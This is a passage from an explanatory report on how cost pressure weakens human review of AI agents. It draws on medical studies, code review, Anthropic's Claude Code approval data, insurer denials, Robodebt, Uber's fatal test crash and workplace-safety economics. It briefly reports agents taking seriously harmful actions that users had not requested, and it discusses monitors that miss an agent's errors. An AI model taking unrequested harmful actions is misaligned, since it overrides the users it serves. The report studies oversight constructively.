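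That comparison is a little unfair to the combination. An employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better, and when the winner is picked after the experiment, some of its advantage is luck. The studies also measure average performance, sometimes including speed. A reviewer who wrongly overrules an agent on ten small claims but stops one mistaken payment of €1 million has made the agent's decisions less accurate on average but still saved the company money.

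In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five experienced specialists set the standard for a correct diagnosis. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, and they took 4% longer when they had them.

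The average combined opposite effects: radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and worse when it was uncertain. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. They first released the study in 2023, and the AI dates from 2019, so the results are better evidence of how people use advice than of what current systems can do.

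AI alone has also done well in breast cancer screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 cases. Per 1,000 women, the AI detected 9.3 cancers and the radiologists 7.5. The AI would also have called back about 65 women for further tests, compared with 55 for the radiologists. Whether the AI is better depends partly on how a health service weighs about two more cancers found against about ten more women called back.

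So a company can have good reasons to stop checking every decision, particularly where the agent is more accurate than its reviewers and a single error does little harm. It has much less reason to stop where reviewers know things the agent doesn't, as the radiologists did when they had the patient's history. Even where reviewers add nothing to individual decisions, the company still needs someone who can notice when the agent starts to fail and shut it off.

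### Fewer readings by the same radiologists

A Swedish trial shows that a health service can reduce human review without removing it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

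| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to interim results cited in a January 2026 report by ecancer. If each woman's mammogram would otherwise be read twice, that means about 88% of the mammograms had one reader and the other 12% had two.

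The trial's main measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, because these include cancers that the radiologists had missed. The difference between the rates with and without AI was not statistically significant. The true rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, which met the trial's goal of showing that it was not more than 20% higher.

The researchers compared two ways of using radiologists, so the trial can't show whether the AI could have done as well alone. They also followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed, which a three-month pilot could not do. The time the radiologists saved is a soft benefit unless the hospital cuts jobs or other spending, so an ROI calculation could undervalue it.

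AI support doesn't always help radiologists find more cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test with 758 exams, half of them from women with cancer. After two radiologists read and discussed each exam, they detected 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. But they correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women without AI and 86% with it. The AI had been set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The Swedish trial's results may therefore depend on how the screening program set up the AI and which exams it gave to two radiologists.

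### Cheaper ways to check

A company can also lower the cost of each check. Catalini and colleagues point out that people don't need to understand how an agent works if they can easily verify its output. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how an AI system found it, and ordinary software can confirm that an invoice matches its order and delivery record.

Good logs reduce the time it takes to find an error in work that is harder to verify, which lowers the feedback time, t, in the model. With K and S both at 0.8, people could afford to check only tasks below 0.4. If logs halved t for every task, that limit would rise to 0.8, and people could afford to check everything employers had automated. Catalini and colleagues favor logs that nobody can secretly alter. Such a log can show which policy document a claims agent consulted, but someone still has to judge whether the agent applied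 the right clause.

Sampling saves more time. Catalini and colleagues expect it to become unavoidable, because companies can add agents much faster than they can train experts. In the earlier example, there were 10,000 invoices with 100 errors, and each check took a person three minutes. Suppose that people catch every error in the invoices they check, and that an automated monitor flags 90% of the wrong invoices and 5% of the correct ones.

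| Method | Hours of human review | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| People check every invoice | 500 | 100 |
| People check a random 5% | 25 | 5 |
| People check what the monitor flags | 29 | 90 |
| People check what the monitor flags, but it misses half of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spot | 27 | 45 |

The random sample catches few errors, but it lets the company estimate how many there are. It is less useful for rare problems. If a fault affects only ten of the 10,000 invoices, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the largest payments first would prevent more losses for the same money, but the company would learn nothing about errors in small ones.

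The monitor finds far more errors for about the same amount of human time, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the agent. Using a different model for the monitor may help. Simple rules, such as holding any payment to a new bank account, can also help because they don't depend on an AI system reading the invoice correctly.

In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the results. An agent built on a different family of models then audited a random sample, and Vaccaro and colleagues personally checked 30 papers at each stage. They call their own checks a sanity check and note that models from different families may still make similar errors. A sample of 30 is small enough that the true error rate could be almost 10% even if a reviewer finds no mistakes.

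A company can test for shared blind spots by having people check a random sample of the invoices that the monitor did not flag. Reviewers who check 500 of these a month would find about half an error on average if the monitor works as intended, and about three if it misses half of the agent's errors. The company would probably notice the difference within a few months. Checking the sample and the flagged invoices takes just over 50 hours a month, about a tenth of the time needed to check every invoice. But if the monitor works, reviewers would spend 25 hours a month on the sample and find about one error every two months, which a finance department looking for savings could easily see as a waste.

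## How human review weakens after a system is approved

Suppose the claims office buys its agent and keeps ten reviewers. A year later, it may still employ all ten at the same cost of $0.8m, but they may catch far fewer mistakes. This could be because the agent is settling twice as many claims, the reviewers have come to trust it, or their manager expects them to agree with it.

Review that exists only on paper costs as much as effective review, so the problem doesn't show up in a budget. But a finance chief who asks how many errors the reviewers catch will get a low number and may reasonably propose cutting the reviewers. The number may be low because pressure has weakened the review, in which case the same pressure has produced the evidence for abolishing it.

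### More work for each reviewer

At the software company that set out to double its output, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period He and colleagues studied, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews were therefore the kind that takes the least effort. Approving without a comment isn't always careless, since a good two-line fix may not need one. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so easier changes probably don't explain the increase.

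*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human review comments per thousand lines of public code also fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. This is consistent with reviewers having less time for everything, though the data can't confirm that explanation.

Companies often give reviewers AI tools to help them keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI to review code. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling a large number of changes. Interviews suggest that developers adopt AI review because the number of changes is growing, so the survey can't show how much worse off they would be without it.

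### Trusting the machine's answer

Reviewers with enough time may still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. This tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, even when other information contradicts it, is called automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

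| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment measured how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how they work with a real product over months. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also found that experience helps. False alarms from an AI system reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers gave that rating to 63% of the scans with or without the AI. A company that replaces senior reviewers with cheaper junior ones may therefore lose scrutiny even if it keeps the same number of reviewers.

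Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but half were given recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the bias.

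Sources meant to help people check an answer can also mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they judged that a citation supported the wrong answer, compared with only 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the citations were, and a physician who already believed the AI may have read them more generously.

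Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy got worse after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations.

Much of the difference may come from the studies' different denominators. Both of those figures are shares of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right and the reviewer had no wrong answer to reject. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times, which is 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which it could have happened. An employer can use the 2% to see how often the problem occurs, but needs the 35% to see how little protection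 the reviewers offer when the AI fails. The first figure can fall as an AI system improves, even if reviewers stop checking its answers altogether.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure did not give in to wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors when they did. If that holds elsewhere, a manager who cuts the time per case and only counts mistakes could miss that they have become larger. The comparison is based on only 38 cases, too few for the researchers to test it formally.

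Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, checked whether physicians were just adopting the chatbot's assessments. Clinical notes by physicians who used the chatbot were nearly indistinguishable from notes by those who worked without it. This suggests that physicians kept using their own judgment, though it doesn't show how many wrong assessments they would have caught.

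Some of the protection from human review may cost little to restore. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on cases in which half of the chatbot's recommendations contained errors. Some of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, without additional reviewers. The rating can also mislead physicians if the three models make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

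### Approving by habit

A company that keeps a human in the loop may ask that person to approve dozens of actions a day. People can then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

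To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one harmless permission request in each session with a dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

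An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the commands it let through, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the total to 943. This is a strong argument against paying people to approve every command.

The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, whatever the safety benefits. It published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and reported that business users who adopted the check completed about 25% more pull requests.

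Evidence from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had already weakened human review themselves. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission requests or set Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Review can thus shrink because the person doing the work wants to finish it, without any decision by a finance department.

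### Earned trust or fatigue

People may also approve fewer actions manually because they have learned what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops) among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

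Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. The rise in interruptions suggests that at least some experienced users are still watching.

There are reasons to be careful with that interpretation. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, but someone who has turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if that person watched less closely. Some interruptions also aren't acts of oversight. Users made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. And people who disliked working with the agent probably quit long before their 750th session.

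If people review less closely because they have learned to trust the agent, they should relax where it has done well and stay alert where it has not. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which looks like earned trust. If people are tired, their attention should instead fall as the number of requests grows, however reliable the agent is. This seems to have happened among the paid testers.

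Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. The gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones, so a company could get better oversight by asking for fewer approvals. However, users may reject more plans simply because they have more opinions about them.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But people were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved in the work that is hardest to understand. As in Anthropic's Economic Index, Claude made the classifications and could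 not see any later human review. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the pattern may differ at insurers and banks.

Even well-earned trust is a poor guide to rare failures, such as the claims agent's $50m mistake. An employer can test whether reviewers are still alert by occasionally planting a harmless error, as Anthropic did with its testers.

### When the vendor earns nothing from a handover

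The contract for an agent can also discourage human involvement. Some vendors of customer service agents charge a fee for each case the agent resolves without a person and nothing for cases it hands over to staff.

Intercom introduced this pricing for its agent, Fin, in 2023, at $0.99 per resolution. A case counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. Zendesk announced similar pricing in 2024. Salesforce launched Agentforce that year at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem, and added a price per action in 2025.

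Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 for each conversation its agent resolves, and the agent resolves 6,000 of 10,000 conversations a month. The vendor earns $5,940. If the vendor makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 500 more customers give up and are counted as resolved, it earns another $495. The buyer also saves staff time, so neither company has an immediate financial reason to object. If the vendor charged a flat price per conversation, it would earn the same in both cases.

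Per-resolution pricing also gives vendors a reason to improve their agents, because they earn nothing from failures. There seems to be no published evidence that this pricing leads to fewer handovers. Comparing companies would not settle the matter, because companies whose customers ask easy questions have the most to gain from paying per resolution. A better test would change the pricing while keeping the agent and the customers the same, and count how many people came back with the same problem.

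### Claims denied in bulk

Health insurers save money when they deny a claim, so they have a financial interest in how their reviewers work. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that a system at the insurer Cigna flagged claims when a test did not match the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

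At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If a doctor had spent three minutes on each one, they would have taken 15,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 47 doctors. A doctor was formally responsible for every denial, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

Cigna replied that the system was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for that treatment themselves. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by Cigna members go ahead.

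ProPublica described a presentation in which Cigna estimated that adding one more test to the system would save about $2.4m a year. This shows that Cigna counted the savings from denials, but not that it chose batch signing to get them. The system let doctors sign without opening a file, so review doesn't seem to have weakened gradually in this case.

UnitedHealth is in a dispute over whether staff were free to disagree with an algorithm. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. Ross and Herman (2023), of the health news outlet STAT, reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline.

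Suppose a case manager has 25 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, and the target applies to the whole group. The total is 500 days, so a 1% margin is five days. Extending one patient's stay by a week would miss the target unless the case manager shortened someone else's. The case manager has the time and information to disagree with the predictions but is punished for doing so often, so the review becomes a formality.

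UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. Families of patients sued in November 2023, alleging that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure is not the tool's overall error rate, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases may be more likely to. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

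If STAT's account is right, the target weakened the review and clearly could save the insurer money. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which receive a fixed payment per member, so the insurer keeps what it saves when a stay is shorter. But the company could also have wanted to reduce unexplained differences between case managers. Internal documents about why it tightened the target from 3% to 1% would be better evidence of its motive than the savings alone.

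### Robodebt's missing checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple rules rather than modern AI, but investigators documented its financial motive unusually well. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, and the minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

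The department had long compared the income that recipients declared with tax records, and a mismatch used to be a reason for staff to review the file. Under Robodebt, the system could average a person's yearly income over every fortnight of the year and calculate a debt from the result. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The average is A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. An employee who looked at the payslips would have seen the mistake, but now the recipient had to find the payslips and prove that the debt was wrong.

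iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as "extremely rigid" and unable to go beyond its defined rules. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about A$2,000 each. In 2020, a year after the scheme was found unlawful, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement.

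Of the cases here, Robodebt is the strongest evidence that financial pressure caused the loss of review. The commissioner who investigated it, Catherine Holmes, wrote about how far public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" (quoted by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, 2024). Recovering money from so many people would have saved much less if staff had checked each case.

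The demand for savings was not the only cause of the failure of Australia's Robodebt scheme. Holmes also criticized the lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the legal problem. The Australian Government's *Government Response* notes that one government introduced the scheme, a second expanded it and a third defended it until the last minute. With honest legal advice, officials facing the same demand might have looked for savings elsewhere.

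### Uber's second operator

Uber used to put two people in each of its self-driving test cars. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

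On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

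Each car had a camera pointed at the operator that could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash. She had driven the same route 73 times and earned a bonus for her performance in late 2017, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

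The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Research it cites found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Yet Uber's cars needed human intervention every 13 miles on average, slightly more than the length of the 11.2-mile test route, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). An operator can apparently lose focus even when a system needs intervention often.

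Uber told investigators that switching from two operators per car to one let it put more test cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made the recording task simple enough for one person. The company could double its testing without hiring more operators. The NTSB found that the change removed a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. Fortune (2018) reports that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change.

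This was pressure to get more from the same staff, but not a demand for a financial return, since Uber was still developing the cars. Its new chief executive had considered shutting down the self-driving unit, and the Arizona team was eager to show him progress. That eagerness may have made the team want more cars on the road, but neither the NTSB nor the news reports establish that it led to the staffing change.

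Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing in December 2018. A second operator in the car that crashed might have told the first to put her phone away. Uber also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

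## What financial pressure did to safety spending in other industries

There seems to be little direct evidence of how a company's review of AI systems changes when it is short of money or close to missing a financial target. Researchers have studied the same pressures in factories, mines and airlines, where a company can save by cutting training, maintenance and supervision.

Safety spending resembles human review of AI in several ways. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that companies don't generally track it, that its benefits arrive slowly, and that serious accidents are too rare for managers to estimate convincingly what preventing them is worth. Many safety measures also slow work down. The aluminum producer Alcoa, for example, limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour. Safety specialists repeatedly told Cohn and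 Wardlaw that budgets were an obstacle. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 employees, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

### Injuries at companies that barely reach their earnings target

Stock analysts forecast what a listed company will earn per share each quarter, and investors can react badly if it earns less. When eBay's earnings for the last quarter of 2004 fell one cent per share short of the forecast, its share price dropped 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*.

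Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether more workers get hurt when managers strain to meet earnings forecasts. They matched injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, with financial data on 868 firms from 2002 to 2011. The matched data contained more than 35,000 observations, each covering one workplace for one year.

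Firms that met earnings forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, were the most likely to have strained to reach them. The median injury rate at their workplaces was 4.24 per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After accounting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the firms under pressure.

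The data showed signs of two causes for the injuries. At the firms that barely reached the forecast, 10% more output per employee went with about 1% more injuries, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Injuries also rose when these firms cut discretionary spending unusually deeply. Discretionary spending includes much besides safety, but companies don't report safety spending separately.

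Caskey and Ozel could not assign earnings pressure at random. A surge in orders could raise both earnings and injuries even if no manager was trying to meet analysts' forecasts. On the other hand, the comparison group includes firms that narrowly missed the forecast, whose managers had presumably been under the same pressure. Including those firms would make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Debt and sudden changes in cash

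Cohn and Wardlaw studied companies that had less money to spend, using government injury data on 25,380 workplaces from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years and accounted for trends in its industry and state. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points), its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt. But they found no relationship between injuries and cash balances or cash flow once they compared each workplace with itself.

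They then looked at three events that gave some companies more cash than others for reasons unrelated to safety. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in injuries between the two groups. If injuries fall by 10% at workplaces whose owner received extra cash and by 4% at similar workplaces whose owner did not, the estimated effect of the cash is a six-percentage-point reduction.

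| Event | Workplaces it affected | Estimated fall in injuries if cash flow rises by one standard deviation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax cut on profits brought home from abroad | Those whose owner had foreign profits | 8.7% | The evidence is weaker when both groups come from the same industry |
| Credit crisis of 2007–2008 | Those whose owner had a lot of debt to repay in 2008 | 11.9% | Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis |
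| Changes in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces that belonged to oil producers | 8.4% | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

A standard deviation is a large change, almost 15% of a company's assets. The tax cut brought in only about a quarter of that, and the estimated fall in injuries from the tax cut is about 2.4%. None of the three tests is conclusive, but they have different weaknesses and all find effects in the same direction.

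An older study reached the opposite conclusion about debt. Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* examined 5,492 OSHA inspections at 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable firms had better safety records, as Cohn and Wardlaw would expect, but firms with more debt generally did too.

The studies may disagree because Golbe and Filer counted violations of safety rules rather than injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw note that a company can cut spending in ways that put workers at risk without breaking a rule. Golbe and Filer suggest that indebted firms may favor equipment that outsiders can easily monitor, and so comply with the standards without becoming safer overall. A company using AI could likewise keep the sign-off that auditors ask about but give reviewers less time to read each file.

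### Too little cash or too much to gain from producing

If a shortage of money were the only problem, safety should improve when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain why it might not. In a simplified form of their model, a mine chooses its output and its safety equipment to maximize

Profit = pq − κA(q, T, E) − RE

Here p is the price of the metal and q is the amount the mine produces. A is the number of accidents, which depends on output, safety training (T) and safety equipment (E), and κ is what each accident costs the mine. R is the price of using the equipment, which is lower for a company in good financial health.

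A higher metal price has opposite effects on safety. It improves the mine's finances, which lowers R, so the mine can afford more equipment. But an hour of training costs more in lost production, so the mine trains its workers less and digs faster.

Charles and colleagues compared the prices of 16 metals with the records of US mines from 1983 to 2015 to find out whether higher prices make mines safer, by giving them more money, or less safe, by giving them more reason to produce. World markets set these prices, and no single American mine can influence them. When the price of a mine's metal rose 10%, injuries per full-time worker rose about 1.5% in the next quarter, and routine inspections found about 1.3% more safety violations. The incentive to produce more therefore outweighed the benefit of the extra money.

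Charles and colleagues also isolated the effect of money. Suppose a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine. If the price of silver rises, the company can give some of the extra cash to the gold mine, where an hour of lost production costs no more than before. In cases like this, a 10% rise in the price of the other mines' metals reduced injuries at a mine by about 0.2%. The effect may look small partly because the researchers could not observe how much cash each mine received.

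Human review of AI could therefore shrink even at a company with plenty of money. The software company that doubled its output put no limit on what developers spent on AI, yet a growing share of its code went unreviewed. A claims office with a profitable new agent may likewise be willing to buy better monitoring software but not to let claims wait for a reviewer. Monitoring software is like the safety equipment in the model, and the reviewer's time is like training.

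### Whether unsafe companies pay for it

Cutting safety spending doesn't necessarily make a company richer. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value the following year. They estimate that an injury costs the company roughly $99,000, and suggest that much of this is the higher pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. They advise caution about the figure, since bad management could cause both injuries and a low value. If the figure is roughly right, some of the companies that cut safety spending were giving up a good investment because they needed the cash.

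*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson et al., 2020) examined 25 years of records on more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon and found that those that provided a safe workplace were generally less likely to survive. Organizations with injury claims lasted up to 56% longer than those with none, according to Oregon State University, and the difference was greatest among large, older companies. Expensive claims were more likely to threaten young, small or fast-growing organizations.

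The university acknowledges in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020) that the data could not show why organizations with claims lasted longer. Those organizations may have saved money on safety or worked faster. But an organization that stays open longer has more years in which someone can get hurt, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the researchers accounted for that.

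The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cohn and Wardlaw measured the value of listed companies, while Pagell and colleagues measured whether organizations of all kinds stayed in operation, even if they changed owners, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. A company can lose value because of injuries and still stay open for decades. For AI, this means competition may not quickly drive out companies that review too little, even if the errors cost them money.

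### When investors improve safety

Analysts set the forecasts that managers strain to reach, but they also monitor managers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that injury rates were 16.4% lower at firms with many analysts (the 75th percentile) than at firms with few (the 25th). To better test whether coverage affects injuries, they looked at firms that lost analysts because a brokerage closed or merged. Injury rates at these firms' workplaces were then 33.2% higher than at similar workplaces.

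Bradley and colleagues got this result after accounting for whether a firm had barely reached its forecast, so both findings could be true. Having more analysts may generally make a company more careful, even if it is tempted to cut corners when a forecast is just within reach. But Abdulsalam, in *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, also used brokerage mergers and found that firms treated employees better after losing analysts. Treatment of employees is a broader measure than injuries, which may explain some of the disagreement.

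Demand for a high return doesn't always seem to make workplaces more dangerous. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell by 11.1% to 15.0% after buyouts of listed US companies, compared with similar workplaces. Job cuts don't seem to explain the fall, because they were concentrated at workplaces that were already relatively safe.

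Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries fell less where the buyer used more debt, which fits the earlier finding that debt makes workplaces more dangerous. They fell more at companies that had been under more short-term pressure, for example from shareholders who traded often. Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative. Still, a buyer who plans to sell the company in several years has a reason to prevent problems that a manager worried about the next quarter might ignore. A finance chief who gives an AI project three years to pay off may likewise be less tempted to cut its reviewers than one who wants savings by the end of the year.

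Coal mines are a closer parallel to rare AI failures. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed mines that passed between private and stock-market ownership. Under listed companies, safety violations linked to accidents that inspectors considered unlikely rose by nearly 57%, but those linked to the most probable accidents did not rise. Coal output per hour rose 13.2%. Managers seem to have gained productivity by accepting risks that would seldom lead to an accident in any one year. Similarly, a claims office without reviewers may run for years before its agent makes a $50m mistake.

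The increase in violations came entirely in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that outside shareholders can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers of listed companies feel the most pressure to raise productivity when prices drop. When an inspection office moved farther away, violations and productivity rose at mines that listed companies owned, but not at other mines.

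By contrast, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, a study not limited to mining, that listed firms had fewer injuries than comparable private ones. They attribute this to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries increased more at listed firms than at private ones. The mining results may differ because federal inspectors visit every coal mine regularly, whoever owns it, so a stock-market listing adds less scrutiny for a mine than for a warehouse.

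### Why airline studies disagree

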